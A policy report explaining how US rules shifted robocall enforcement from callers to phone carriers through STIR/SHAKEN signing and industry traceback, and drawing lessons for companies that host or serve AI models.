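# Robocall controls by phone carriers as a model for intermediaries that could limit AI misuse

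## How a phone call travels, and why enforcement moved from callers to carriers

A robocall is a phone call that an autodialer places, or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are legal, such as those schools use to announce closures and pharmacies use to say that a prescription is ready. Others are illegal sales calls or fraud. People in the United States received about 4.2 billion legal and illegal robocalls in April 2026, or roughly 13 per person, according to *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

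For nearly thirty years, American law mostly targeted the people who made illegal calls. Since 2019 it has also placed much heavier demands on carriers, the phone companies that pass calls along. A carrier must now vouch digitally for the calling number, help investigators find where a suspect call came from, and refuse traffic from carriers that the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has removed from its registry.

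AI misuse looks similar, at least on the surface. Someone who wants to use an AI model for fraud usually relies on an intermediary company, which may run the model, rent out the computers or supply the model file. Whether such companies could do what carriers now do depends on how the phone network works and why punishing callers achieved so little.

### The path of a call

Suppose a dialing firm wants to play a car-warranty pitch to a mobile phone in Ohio. The firm has an account with an originating carrier, often a small one that works over the internet, and gives it the number to call and the number to show on the recipient's screen. If the originating carrier has no direct link to the recipient's carrier, known as the terminating carrier, it passes the call to an intermediate carrier. That carrier may pass it to another, until the call reaches the terminating carrier, which rings the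 phone. If the firm is abroad, the first US-based carrier to receive the call is the gateway carrier.

Each carrier on this route chooses the next one based on price, network maintenance and agreements between carriers, all of which change from moment to moment (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, *Jäger*, 2024), so nobody plans the route from end to end. Deregulation left North America with more than 1,000 phone companies (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, 2024), and a single call can pass through half a dozen of them. Very little information travels with the call, mainly the number that the caller claimed. A carrier in the middle therefore knows only which company handed it the call and which company took it next, while the originating carrier is the only one that deals with the caller.

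Billing records still make a call traceable. Each carrier bills the carrier that sent it the call, and keeps a call detail record to do so. The terminating carrier's record identifies the last intermediate carrier, whose record identifies the carrier before it. An investigator can follow the records back to the originating carrier, and through it to the customer. Without these records, policing calls through carriers would have little chance of working.

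### The number on the screen

Spoofing means showing the called person a number that is not the caller's own. Phone companies have always had decent reasons to permit it. A business wants its desk phones to show the switchboard number, a doctor calling from a personal phone wants to show the office number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its number. US law forbids spoofing only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

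The network cannot distinguish a doctor from a fraudster. Older phone networks set up calls with a signaling system known as SS7, which sends the calling number along with the call but does not check whether the caller has a right to use it. For decades, few people could fake a number. The caller's local carrier supplied it, and access to an SS7 switch cost too much for individuals and small businesses, according to a paper in *ITU Kaleidoscope 2016*, a telecommunications conference volume.

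Internet calling removed that barrier. Its usual signaling method, the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), lets the customer fill in the "from" field, and the next carrier passes on whatever is there. Once the call crosses into the older network, a number the customer typed looks the same as one a phone company supplied. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), written for the body that sets internet standards, reported that connecting the two kinds of network had given attackers cheap tools for impersonating numbers in bulk, and that no effective standard existed for identifying the calling party.

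### Why penalties on callers failed

Internet calling also made bulk calls almost free. According to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute fifty years ago, and carriers rounded up to the full minute. Wholesale rates to US mobile phones are now below one cent a minute, and many carriers bill in six-second steps. A million very short calls would have cost at least $250,000 at the old rates but cost less than $1,000 today, so a scheme can pay for itself even if almost everyone hangs up.

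Congress and the regulators responded with rules for callers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricted autodialed and recorded calls made without consent. The National Do Not Call Registry followed in 2003, and Congress banned fraudulent spoofing in 2010. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that runs the registry, reported to Congress that the registry held more than 258 million numbers by the end of fiscal year 2025. The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls that year, nearly 1.1 million of them about robocalls. The registry restrains companies that consult it, but fraudsters have no reason to do so. When a victim reports a spoofed number, that number belongs to someone other than the fraudster.

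The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for every unlawful call. One group placed over five billion car-warranty calls in three months of 2021, according to an FCC (2023) order. At $50,000 a call, the penalty would be about $250 trillion. Actual penalties are smaller but still large. Another FCC (2023) order held Rising Eagle, a Texas-linked telemarketing group, liable for $225 million.

Hardly any of this money arrives. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal obtained the FCC's collection records, and its findings appeared as Fox News' *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It's Collected $6,790*. Both sums in the headline cover the period since 2015, which works out at about one dollar collected for every 30,000 imposed. Later years look no better. The Justice Department collected no robocall fines in 2022 or in the first eleven months of 2023, according to FCC figures that the trade site Commsrisk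 quotes. In 2024 the FCC imposed a single $6 million fine for illegal calls, and again neither it nor the Justice Department collected anything. (The Congressional Research Service credits the department with having "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man that year, but the announcement it cites is about a court entering the penalty, which is not the same as the man paying it.)

The FTC does better, but it had collected only about 8% of the court judgments it had won since 2004 ($121 million of $1.5 billion), according to IAPP's *FCC and FTC admit challenges to collecting penalties*. In its 2026 testimony to the Senate, the FTC put its total collections at nearly $400 million from 175 cases. That total includes money for consumers as well as penalties, so dividing it by the older $1.5 billion would not give the agency's current collection rate.

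Fines go uncollected partly because the FCC cannot go to court to collect them itself. It must refer them to the Justice Department, which often cannot find the debtor or has more pressing cases. Of nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, the department actively pursued two. Debtors whom the government does find may have nothing left. Consumer Reports' *Rogues Gallery of Robocallers* includes one whose $2.2 million judgment the FTC suspended on payment of $65,000.

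Collection rates understate the effect of enforcement, because a court order can shut a business down even if its fine goes unpaid. Adei and colleagues still doubt that enforcement does much. They write that defendants often come back under assumed names or others take their place with the same techniques, and that the agencies are too small to bring more than a few of the possible cases. Joshua Bercu, who runs the phone industry's call-tracing group, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that most of the callers his group identifies are criminals or other malicious actors who "are not deterred by fines". Carriers have an obvious interest in the government pursuing criminals instead of regulating carriers, but the official accounts support his claim.

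### The turn to carriers

Carriers are easier for agencies to reach than callers because there are far fewer of them. They also hold the billing records and can stop a call, whereas a fine imposed three years later comes too late to do so. The shift to enforcement through carriers began voluntarily, when the trade association USTelecom set up the Industry Traceback Group. The group looks for the source of a suspect call by asking each carrier in turn who handed it the call. Until then, an agency needed a separate subpoena for every carrier in the chain, and tracing one call could take months.

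Congress put the law behind this work with the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act, or TRACED Act. The act did not give up on callers. It raised penalties and gave the FCC four years to act against intentional violations, where it had previously had one. But its larger effect came through the duties that it led the FCC to place on carriers:

- 2015: USTelecom founds the Industry Traceback Group, and carriers trace calls voluntarily.
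- November 2017: The FCC lets carriers block calls that show a number which should never place calls, such as a bank's incoming-only line.
- December 30, 2019: The TRACED Act becomes law. It requires the FCC to mandate digital signing of calling numbers and to register one industry group to run tracebacks.
- March 2020: The FCC tells large carriers to sign calls on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021. Smaller ones get up to two years longer.
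- 2021: The FCC opens the Robocall Mitigation Database, a register in which a carrier must appear before others may accept its calls. From May, carriers must answer traceback requests promptly.
- 2023: The signing duty reaches gateway carriers in June and nearly all remaining carriers by the end of the year.
- January 2024: The time limit for answering a traceback request becomes 24 hours.
- December 2025: Blocking numbers that should never place calls becomes compulsory.
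- April 2026: The FCC asks for comment on exactly what an originating carrier must learn about a customer before letting it make calls. The existing rule demands some vetting and leaves the steps to the carrier.

Fines can be hard to collect from carriers too. In January 2024 the Justice Department settled with a phone company over billions of illegal robocalls for a $10 million penalty, then suspended payment because the company could not pay. But the government can also threaten a carrier, unlike a caller, by requiring other carriers to refuse its traffic, which would leave it with no business regardless of its finances.

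### The companies between a user and an AI model

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines, while others publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter a published, or open-weight, model, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

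Four kinds of company may stand between a model and its user. An API provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their own models, so every request passes through its servers. An inference host is an API provider that serves open-weight models made by others. A cloud company rents out computing power on which customers run whatever software they choose, including AI models. It knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but does not ordinarily read what they ask a model to do. A model-hosting site, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, distributes model files, and its involvement can end with the download.

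A call to an American phone always needs a terminating carrier to deliver it, however the caller arranges the rest. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model to a suitable computer at home can keep using it without any of the four intermediaries.

### When a third party should police wrongdoing

Legal scholars had a theory for arrangements like these well before robocalls became a national nuisance. Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". He was thinking chiefly of lawyers and accountants, who can decline to help with a client's fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied his framework to internet companies and quotes its four conditions, which in plainer words are these:

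1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that can practicably fall on wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. The third party has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce the third party to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

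The record of uncollected fines largely meets the condition on deterrence for illegal robocalls. Carriers' incentives differ along the call's path. Terminating carriers sell service to people who hate these calls, so they advertise their spam warnings. At the sending end, six-second billing produced what the FCC describes as a cottage industry of internet carriers that specialize in autodialed traffic, many with minimal staff, rented servers and online sign-up. These carriers earn money from the calls that the law is meant to make them refuse.

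Reliable prevention is the hardest of these to achieve. A caller turned away by one carrier can go to any of a thousand competitors, and new ones keep appearing. The Industry Traceback Group came across 275 previously unknown carriers in 2024. Refusing a caller therefore has little effect unless nearly all carriers do it, which is presumably why the FCC's rules make carriers answer for the carriers they deal with as well as for their own customers. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost at the US Supreme Court in 2005. The ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of similar software, because the newest file-sharing networks no longer needed a central service that anyone could shut down.

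Carriers already hold the records needed to trace calls, which reduces the expense of tracing. Identifying illegal calls is harder because the data used to route a call do not show whether it is a school announcement or a scam. When carriers make mistakes, innocent callers' appointment reminders and security alerts go unanswered or arrive labeled as spam. Kraakman counted such harm to third parties among the drawbacks of any scheme of this kind.

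He also distinguished three roles for a gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches over a client through a long relationship. Carriers now play a version of each role when they answer a traceback request, refuse an unregistered carrier's calls, or monitor a customer's traffic. A chaperone needs the most knowledge, and a small carrier with online sign-up is poorly equipped for that role.

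Later writers are warier of this approach. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such liability is very hard to justify, because its defenders must show that adding it to direct penalties deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would, which requires many conditions to hold at once. With robocalls, direct penalties had at least been tried for a long time first. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* grants that making companies enforcers helps regulators who are short of money and staff, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", because a company can cut off a customer without proving anything to a court.

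## STIR/SHAKEN: signing the calling number

Signing is the carrier duty aimed most directly at spoofing. The originating carrier attaches a digital signature to the call, and the terminating carrier checks it before the phone rings. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, wrote the underlying protocols (STIR, for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited). The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body for phone companies, then worked with another industry group to specify how carriers should use them (SHAKEN, for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs).

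A digital signature shows who signed something and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer was careful or honest. This limitation causes much of the trouble with STIR/SHAKEN.

### One call, from signature to check

Suppose the dialing firm has rented the number 202-555-0143 from its originating carrier and is calling 614-555-0178, a mobile phone in Ohio, to play a car-warranty pitch. Its software sends the carrier a call request containing both numbers, written in the internet signaling language SIP.

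The carrier looks up which customer sent the request and whether that customer has a right to the calling number. It then writes a short block of data, a token known as a PASSporT, with these main fields:

- the calling number, 202-555-0143
- the called number, 614-555-0178
- the time at which the carrier created the token, to the second
- the attestation, a letter A, B or C that grades how well the carrier knows the customer and the customer's right to the number
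- the origin identifier, a code that the carrier chooses to stand for a customer, a group of customers or a part of its network (outsiders cannot interpret it, but the carrier can look it up later)

To sign the token, the carrier uses two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the token's contents. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that the token has not changed. The carrier puts the token and signature into a part of the call request called the Identity header, along with the web address of its certificate. The certificate is a file that contains the public key and identifies the carrier as its owner. The carrier then passes the call on.

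The carrier signs the token but does not encrypt it, although FCC documents often misleadingly describe this step as "encrypting" the call information. Every carrier along the route can read the numbers, the time and the letter, but cannot alter them without invalidating the signature.

The terminating carrier downloads the certificate and confirms that an approved company issued it and that it is still valid. It uses the public key to check the signature, then checks that the calling and called numbers in the token match those in the call request and that the time is recent, normally within about a minute. The token includes the called number and the time so that a fraudster can't take a valid token from one of a bank's calls and attach it to thousands of others.

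If everything matches, the call passes. Some phones then show a check mark, and the terminating carrier feeds the result into the software that decides whether to block the call or label it as spam. Nobody has examined what the call is about. The warranty pitch passes every check because the firm rented the number and its carrier knew who the firm was.

### Who may sign

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so the check works only if impostors cannot get certificates that terminating carriers accept. An industry-run Governance Authority sets the conditions for getting a certificate. A Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, applies them and gives each qualifying carrier a credential. The carrier presents this credential to one of 11 approved companies, called Certification Authorities, to get a certificate. Certificates expire, so the carrier must present a valid credential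 again to get new ones.

The conditions are mostly paperwork. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for tightening the system, lists them. A carrier must have a current revenue form on file with the FCC, hold a company code that identifies it to other carriers, and appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The process doesn't test whether the carrier is a legitimate business.

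The Governance Authority counted more than 1,900 participating carriers in its report on 2025 (STI-GA, 2026). The Robocall Mitigation Database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026. Part of the difference comes from resellers that cannot sign calls because they own no switching equipment, so a wholesale carrier signs their customers' calls. A carrier with its own equipment may also hire another company to sign. Under FCC rules in force since September 18, 2025, the carrier must still choose the attestation itself and use its own certificate, so the signature identifies the carrier responsible (FCC, 2025).

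The Governance Authority can revoke the credential of a carrier that breaks the rules, for instance by giving attestations it has no basis for, but it has rarely done so. It told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked credentials only from carriers that did not pay their fees or did not supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It has also revoked some after FCC enforcement actions. Other carriers that drew complaints corrected their violations and kept or regained the right to sign. As far as the FCC knows, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a Certification Authority.

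Revoking a carrier's right to sign calls would not by itself cut the carrier off. As of May 2026, no general rule required other carriers to refuse a call just because it was unsigned.

### What the three letters mean

The ATIS standard defines the attestation levels by what the signing carrier knows:

| Level | What the carrier claims | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the internet-based phone network, has an authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer, and has verified the customer's association with the calling number. | Whether the call is honest or legal, and how carefully the carrier checked |
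| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the association with the number. | Also whether the customer has any right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever placed the call, or cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B. | Also who placed the call |

An A therefore means that a carrier vouches for a customer and a number, but the customer may still be lying. The carrier may also know less than the definition suggests, because the standard lets each carrier decide what gives a customer a "legitimate right" to a number. The customer may even be a reseller whose own customers the signing carrier has never dealt with. In October 2025 the FCC proposed to let carriers show people that a call had an A only if they also showed the caller's verified identity.

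A low grade does not prove spoofing either. The doctor who shows the office number when calling from a personal phone may get a B, because the mobile carrier did not issue that number and may be unable to check it. The same happens to any business that gets its numbers from one company and places its calls through another. Convo, a video relay service that lets deaf people make phone calls through an interpreter, told the FCC that its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C. Convo feared that other carriers would then block those calls or mark them as spam.

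Even so, a C has some use. The signature identifies the carrier that added it, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

### Robocallers got signatures too

If signing had shut robocallers out, most unwanted calls should have arrived unsigned once carriers had adopted it. Prasad and colleagues tested this with two honeypots, which are sets of phone numbers that exist only to attract unwanted calls.

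Their own honeypot, the Robocall Observatory, ran from April 2019 to May 2024 and received just over ten million calls. It answered some of them with a recorded "Hello" and saved up to 60 seconds of what followed. From November 2021 it also stored each call's signature data, for about 3.2 million calls in total. The other, a commercial honeypot called RRAPTOR, plays a series of prompts to keep the caller talking. It supplied 948,775 calls from January to May 2024.

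The share of calls to the Observatory that had a signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. The most common grade in 2024 was an A, which 51.2% of calls to the Observatory and 44.3% of calls to RRAPTOR had. The two honeypots use different numbers and treat callers differently, so their rough agreement makes it unlikely that the result is specific to either one. Prasad and colleagues conclude that robocallers have adapted to signing.

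"Adapted" may be slightly too strong, because smaller carriers' deadlines for signing fell within the same period. Signatures were spreading to calls in general, so a robocaller who changed nothing could have started getting them. Some calls to the honeypots were also misdials or legal robocalls. Still, most unsolicited calls to these lines could get a signature, and about half could get the best grade.

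### How much an A tells the recipient

Whether an A attestation is useful depends on how often ordinary calls get one. The available figures come from TransNexus, which sells signing and robocall-prevention software, and TNS, which sells services that analyze and label calls. Both companies benefit if carriers decide they need more of these products.

According to TNS (2026), about 85% of the traffic that the seven largest US carriers exchanged with other carriers in the first half of 2026 was signed, compared with about 20% for smaller carriers. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of carriers that use TransNexus products, reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share in more than five years of monthly figures. The share with an A-level attestation was 33.8%.

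| | A | B | C | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall Observatory, 2024 | 51% | 14% | 14% | 21% |
| RRAPTOR, January to May 2024 | 44% | 13% | 25% | 18% |
| Calls reaching TransNexus' customers, August 2026 | 34% | 6% | 8% | 45% |

(The vendor's row does not add up to 100%, and TransNexus does not explain the gap.)

The table does not establish that unwanted calls get an A more often than ordinary ones, because the figures come from different years and networks. The Observatory's phone numbers are internet lines, where a signature is more likely to arrive with the call. Without these differences, the ratio of 33.8% to RRAPTOR's 44.3%, about 0.76, would make an A slight evidence that a call is unwanted.

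A fairer comparison uses calls from the same carriers in the same month. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 3.2% of all calls as robocalls, but only 1.6% of calls with an A. The odds that a call was not a robocall were therefore about 30 to 1 overall (96.8 to 3.2) and about 62 to 1 for calls with an A (98.4 to 1.6). The shares of calls that got an A work out at about 34% for other calls and 17% for robocalls, which also shows that an A roughly doubled the odds. For calls with a C, the odds were only about 12 to 1.

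Doubling the odds that a call is legitimate helps software that combines many clues, but it should not reassure someone deciding whether to trust a caller. If one in ten calls to a particular phone is a scam robocall, the odds in favor of a call are 9 to 1. An A-level attestation that doubles those odds raises them to 18 to 1, which still leaves one scam in every 19 such calls. The calculation also wrongly treats "not a robocall" as "wanted", even though live scammers make unwanted calls and a pharmacy reminder can be a wanted robocall. TNS reports that its systems tag as unwanted 10 to 12% of the traffic that passes the signature check.

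### Signatures that disappear

The Identity header exists only in SIP. The older SS7 signaling cannot carry it, so a call that crosses even one SS7 link loses its token, even if every earlier carrier signed and forwarded the call correctly. Converting the call back to SIP later does not restore the token. The law allows for this by requiring signatures only on the internet-based parts of a carrier's network.

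Coverage can therefore fall while more carriers sign. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) recorded a strong upward trend in the number of participating carriers, but the share of calls arriving with a signature had fallen to 38%, from 49% in October 2024. TransNexus attributed at least part of the decline to calls being routed through older links. The share has since risen, to 44.4% in December 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, and to 54.8% in August 2026.

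Some signatures may be lost deliberately. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scam calls are routed over old links to remove their signatures, though the cheapest route may simply happen to include such a link. A carrier that deliberately uses old links can truthfully claim to sign every call, even though the recipient's carrier never receives the signatures. It is unclear how often this happens, and in 2026 the FCC was still asking how easily carriers could do it.

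### Honest signatures on rented numbers

A robocaller can get an A attestation without faking anything. Internet-calling companies rent out phone numbers, and customers have a right to show the numbers they rent. If the company that assigned the number also places the calls, it can truthfully give them an A. The caller can then switch to another number before complaints accumulate.

Prasad and colleagues write that signing has led to a growing trend of bulk robocalls from legitimate numbers. In their data, callers also change numbers quickly. The 948,775 calls recorded by RRAPTOR came from 544,129 different numbers, or fewer than two calls per number. That count includes both spoofed and rented numbers, so it can't be used to tell how common renting is. Whether a number is spoofed or rented, a report about it is unlikely to help much in recognizing the next call.

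The FCC (2025) similarly announced in December 2025 that bad actors were getting around both signing and call tracing by using the many internet-calling companies with access to numbers. It extended robocall-related certification duties to more of these companies. In March 2026 it asked for comment on ways to track who holds a number as it passes from one company to the next.

Signing did achieve something, because a robocaller who rents a number leaves a customer record with the supplier, which someone spoofing a stranger's number can avoid leaving. But that record is only as reliable as the supplier's identity checks.

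### Carriers that sign anything

Other callers spoof numbers and still get an A. TNS found A attestations on 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026. The American Bankers Association commissioned an analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. An A on a spoofed call is false because the carrier claims to have verified the caller's right to use the number, which the caller didn't have.

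The clearest errors involve numbers that nobody could have a right to use, such as numbers that no company has assigned to a customer. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57%. A year later TNS put the figure at about 1.6% for invalid numbers in general. That would be a large improvement, but the earlier and later figures may count different things.

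Some carriers are probably confused about what counts as verifying a number that another company assigned, and the standard leaves them a lot of room. The FCC treats this lack of detail as the main cause of improper attestations by carriers in general, but considers dishonest carriers the bigger problem overall. Even honest carriers earn money from the calls they are meant to vet. The carrier in the New Hampshire case involving a cloned Biden voice had relied on little more than its customer's general assurance about the numbers the customer would use.

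The attestation letter is close to worthless for calls from the carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among the calls they sign. TransNexus identifies the top ten each month. In July 2026 these ten gave an A to 98.6% of their signed calls, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). In August the share was 71%, and most of the rest had a C.

The signer's identity is much more informative. ZipDX, a phone company that also shared data with Prasad and colleagues, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analyzed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The standard's designers expected carriers to acquire reputations from the calls they signed, and terminating carriers to treat calls accordingly. TransNexus still urges terminating carriers to do so. An AI company that certified its own customers would have the same conflict of interest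 as a carrier, so its record would probably also be more informative than its certificates.

### What signing was meant to do

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN reply that critics are judging it by the wrong standard. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations whose members compete with the largest carriers, point out that in its first three-yearly assessment, in 2022, the FCC chose to judge signing by how well it authenticates calling numbers rather than by whether illegal calls had fallen. *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025), from a group of internet-calling companies, likewise describes signing as one important tool "among many".

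Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark, which doesn't certify what a letter says. That is a fair answer to the complaint that signed calls are often scams. Signatures can also help investigators find robocallers, a benefit that the share of signed robocalls doesn't measure. If a suspect call arrives with its signature intact, an investigator can see at once which carrier signed it, without working back through every carrier on the route. ZipDX estimates that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks.

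But the reply does not address false attestations. When a spoofed bank number gets an A attestation, STIR/SHAKEN has failed to authenticate the calling number, which is the job its defenders chose for it. A terminating carrier also cannot authenticate the 45% of calls that reach it unsigned. INCOMPAS and CCA acknowledge that older links are a problem and want the FCC to set terms for carriers to connect their networks over the internet. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* found that eight of the 13 submissions it reviewed mentioned those links, while five mentioned improper A attestations.

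The FCC's view has become more critical, or at least more specific. In 2022 it found signing effective as designed, but cautioned that the benefits depend on carriers applying it properly, as summarized in FCC (2024). *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Two Periodic TRACED Act Obligations* (2025) asked how well signing worked "as a tool to combat illegal robocalls", which is a harder test. In its second assessment, in December 2025, the FCC credited signing with helping tracebacks and supplying information to call-blocking software. But it acknowledged that carriers apply the system inconsistently and give improper attestations, which can lead the software to block or label the wrong calls.

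### The proposals of May 2026

On May 20, 2026 the FCC voted to seek comment on a long list of changes, which it released the next day. They were proposals at that point, with comments due 30 days after official publication and replies 30 days after that. The FCC proposed to write the three attestation levels into its own rules, which would make a false A easier to punish, and to spell out what a carrier must do before giving one:

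- For an A or a B, the carrier would first have to meet the FCC's duties to know its customer, or to know its upstream provider if the customer is another carrier.
- For an A, the carrier would need to have assigned the number itself. Otherwise it could accept a delegate certificate, with which the company that did assign the number proves cryptographically that the customer may use it. The FCC also asked whether other kinds of evidence should count.
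- A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would not be enough.
- Carriers could not deliberately grade a call too high or too low, or make customers pay for a better letter. (ZipDX told the FCC that some carriers grade too low because such calls attract less scrutiny.)
- A reseller that deals directly with the caller would choose the letter, and the wholesale carrier would sign accordingly.

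The rule for resellers would leave the decision to the company that knows the caller. But it could also require a wholesale carrier to sign a call with an A-level attestation when it knows nothing about the caller. The FCC raises this problem itself.

Other proposals address missing signatures. One would bar carriers from deliberately sending a call over an older link when they could use one that preserves the signature. Another would require intermediate and terminating carriers to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet links, except emergency calls and calls that gateway carriers receive from abroad. Dishonest carriers might respond by abandoning internet links altogether, since unsigned calls from older links would still get through, and the FCC asks how it could prevent that.

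The Governance Authority would have to investigate applicants before letting them sign, including their owners, finances and any past enforcement against them. It would also have to act on information from the Industry Traceback Group and from companies that analyze calls, without waiting for a formal complaint. The FCC asks whether ten business days is long enough to review evidence against a carrier, but notes that a bad carrier can send many calls in a short time.

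These changes would most affect carriers that sign any call, and should recover some of the missing signatures. They would do less about robocalls from rented numbers. A carrier that assigns a number to a robocaller for a week could still give the calls an A-level attestation if the customer had passed its identity checks.

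## The Industry Traceback Group: finding where a call entered the network

A signature identifies the carrier that let a call into the network only if that carrier signed the call and the signature stays with the call to its destination. Traceback doesn't need signatures because it relies on billing records that carriers already keep. In July 2020, the FCC registered the Industry Traceback Group to run tracebacks, and it has kept the group in that role since.

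### One call, five carriers

Suppose the car-warranty call crossed five carriers on its way to the phone in Ohio. Carrier 1 took it from the dialing firm, carriers 2, 3 and 4 passed it along, and carrier 5 rang the phone. The trace runs backward:

1. The group receives a sample call. Bercu lists the sources as call-analytics companies, honeypots, and referrals from law enforcement or industry. The sample comes with the calling number, the called number, the date and time, and a description of what happened.
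2. The group checks that there is evidence of illegality and that whoever wants the trace is authorized to request one. Its web portal then gives the trace a number.
3. The portal notifies carrier 5, which has 24 hours to look up the call and answer a single question. The Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), a presentation for Southeast Asian governments, words it as "Who handed this call to you?"
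4. Carrier 5 names carrier 4, which gets the same question and its own 24 hours. Carrier 4 names carrier 3, and so on down to carrier 1.
5. Carrier 1 finds that the call came from a customer rather than another carrier, which ends the chain. It identifies the customer and tells the group what it has done about the account.

The two phone numbers and the time of a call are enough to identify one record in each carrier's files. A scam email written with an AI model has no similar details linking it to a record in the API provider's logs, so the provider would have to search them for the email's wording, which the scammer may have changed.

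Kevin Rupy, a telecommunications lawyer who helped develop the group, told a House subcommittee that federal and state agencies can read the results directly in the portal (*Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, 2026). Agencies also send the group subpoenas, and the FCC cites the replies as evidence in its orders. The group is testing a way to share results with banks too.

Bercu says that traces now take hours or days. If all five carriers used their full 24 hours, this one would take five days. An FCC order (2026) lists requests that some carriers ignored, with the time of each call and the time the carrier was notified. It lists 47 for the eight carriers that the FCC later cut off. The median gap between call and notification was between five and six days, long enough for a robocaller to place a great many calls, and the longest was almost 20 days. These gaps include any delay before the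 group received the sample, and carriers that ignore requests may not be typical in other ways.

### Where the trail goes cold

Some tracebacks never reach a customer. A carrier may not answer, or may say that it can't find the call in its records, a response that the Industry Traceback Group (2025) described to the FCC as an emerging tactic. Carrier 2 may also have bought its traffic from an impostor that used a real carrier's name and a lookalike web domain. In these cases the group now assigns responsibility to the carrier that named the impostor or the silent company as the source of the call. Carrier 2 therefore has a reason to find out who carrier 1 is before accepting its calls.

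Even a completed trace can identify the wrong party. In about 7% of traces completed in 2024, carriers said that someone had broken into a customer's system or account and used it to place the calls. Other callers use a SIM box, a device that places calls through many mobile SIM cards at once. One very busy customer then looks to the mobile carrier like thousands of ordinary ones. Bercu sees one advantage for enforcement, since a SIM box usually needs someone physically in the United States, whom the police can arrest.

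The group also collects call signatures during its traces. In 70% of its 2024 traces, it could identify a carrier that had signed the call. But in 336 traces of calls with an A attestation, the signer and the originating carrier were different companies, so an investigator who relied on the signature alone would have gone to the wrong one. Nine carriers had signed calls with an A but did not appear anywhere on the recorded routes.

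### Why competitors may share call records, and who pays

US law treats records of who called whom as confidential, but the Communications Act lets carriers disclose them to protect users and other carriers from "fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful" use of their services. The TRACED Act builds on that exception by providing for a single registered group, which must be a neutral third party and may trace only traffic of that kind. Carriers also disclose little in a trace, because each answer reveals one supplier for one call, and no prices or volumes.

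FCC rules turn this permission into a duty, which also covers requests from the FCC and law enforcement. Each carrier in the Robocall Mitigation Database certifies under penalty of perjury that it will answer these requests on time.

Permission to share records doesn't prevent lawsuits over sharing them. In 2025 Bercu asked Congress to protect the group from "nuisance lawsuits". A bill under discussion in July 2026, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would grant immunity for receiving, sharing and publishing traceback information, according to Rupy. The group's advice to Southeast Asian governments lists a legal basis for sharing data as the second essential, after choosing someone to run the traces, and calls it the one "most often missed". AI companies that wanted to trace misuse across each other's services would first need to settle whether they could legally share records and whether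 they could be sued for doing so.

The industry bears the cost. Bercu told Congress that the industry had committed the time, resources and expertise, but he did not give a budget. Each carrier also has to search its own records. When Adei and colleagues described the operation in 2024, it had a "skeleton staff of a few employees".

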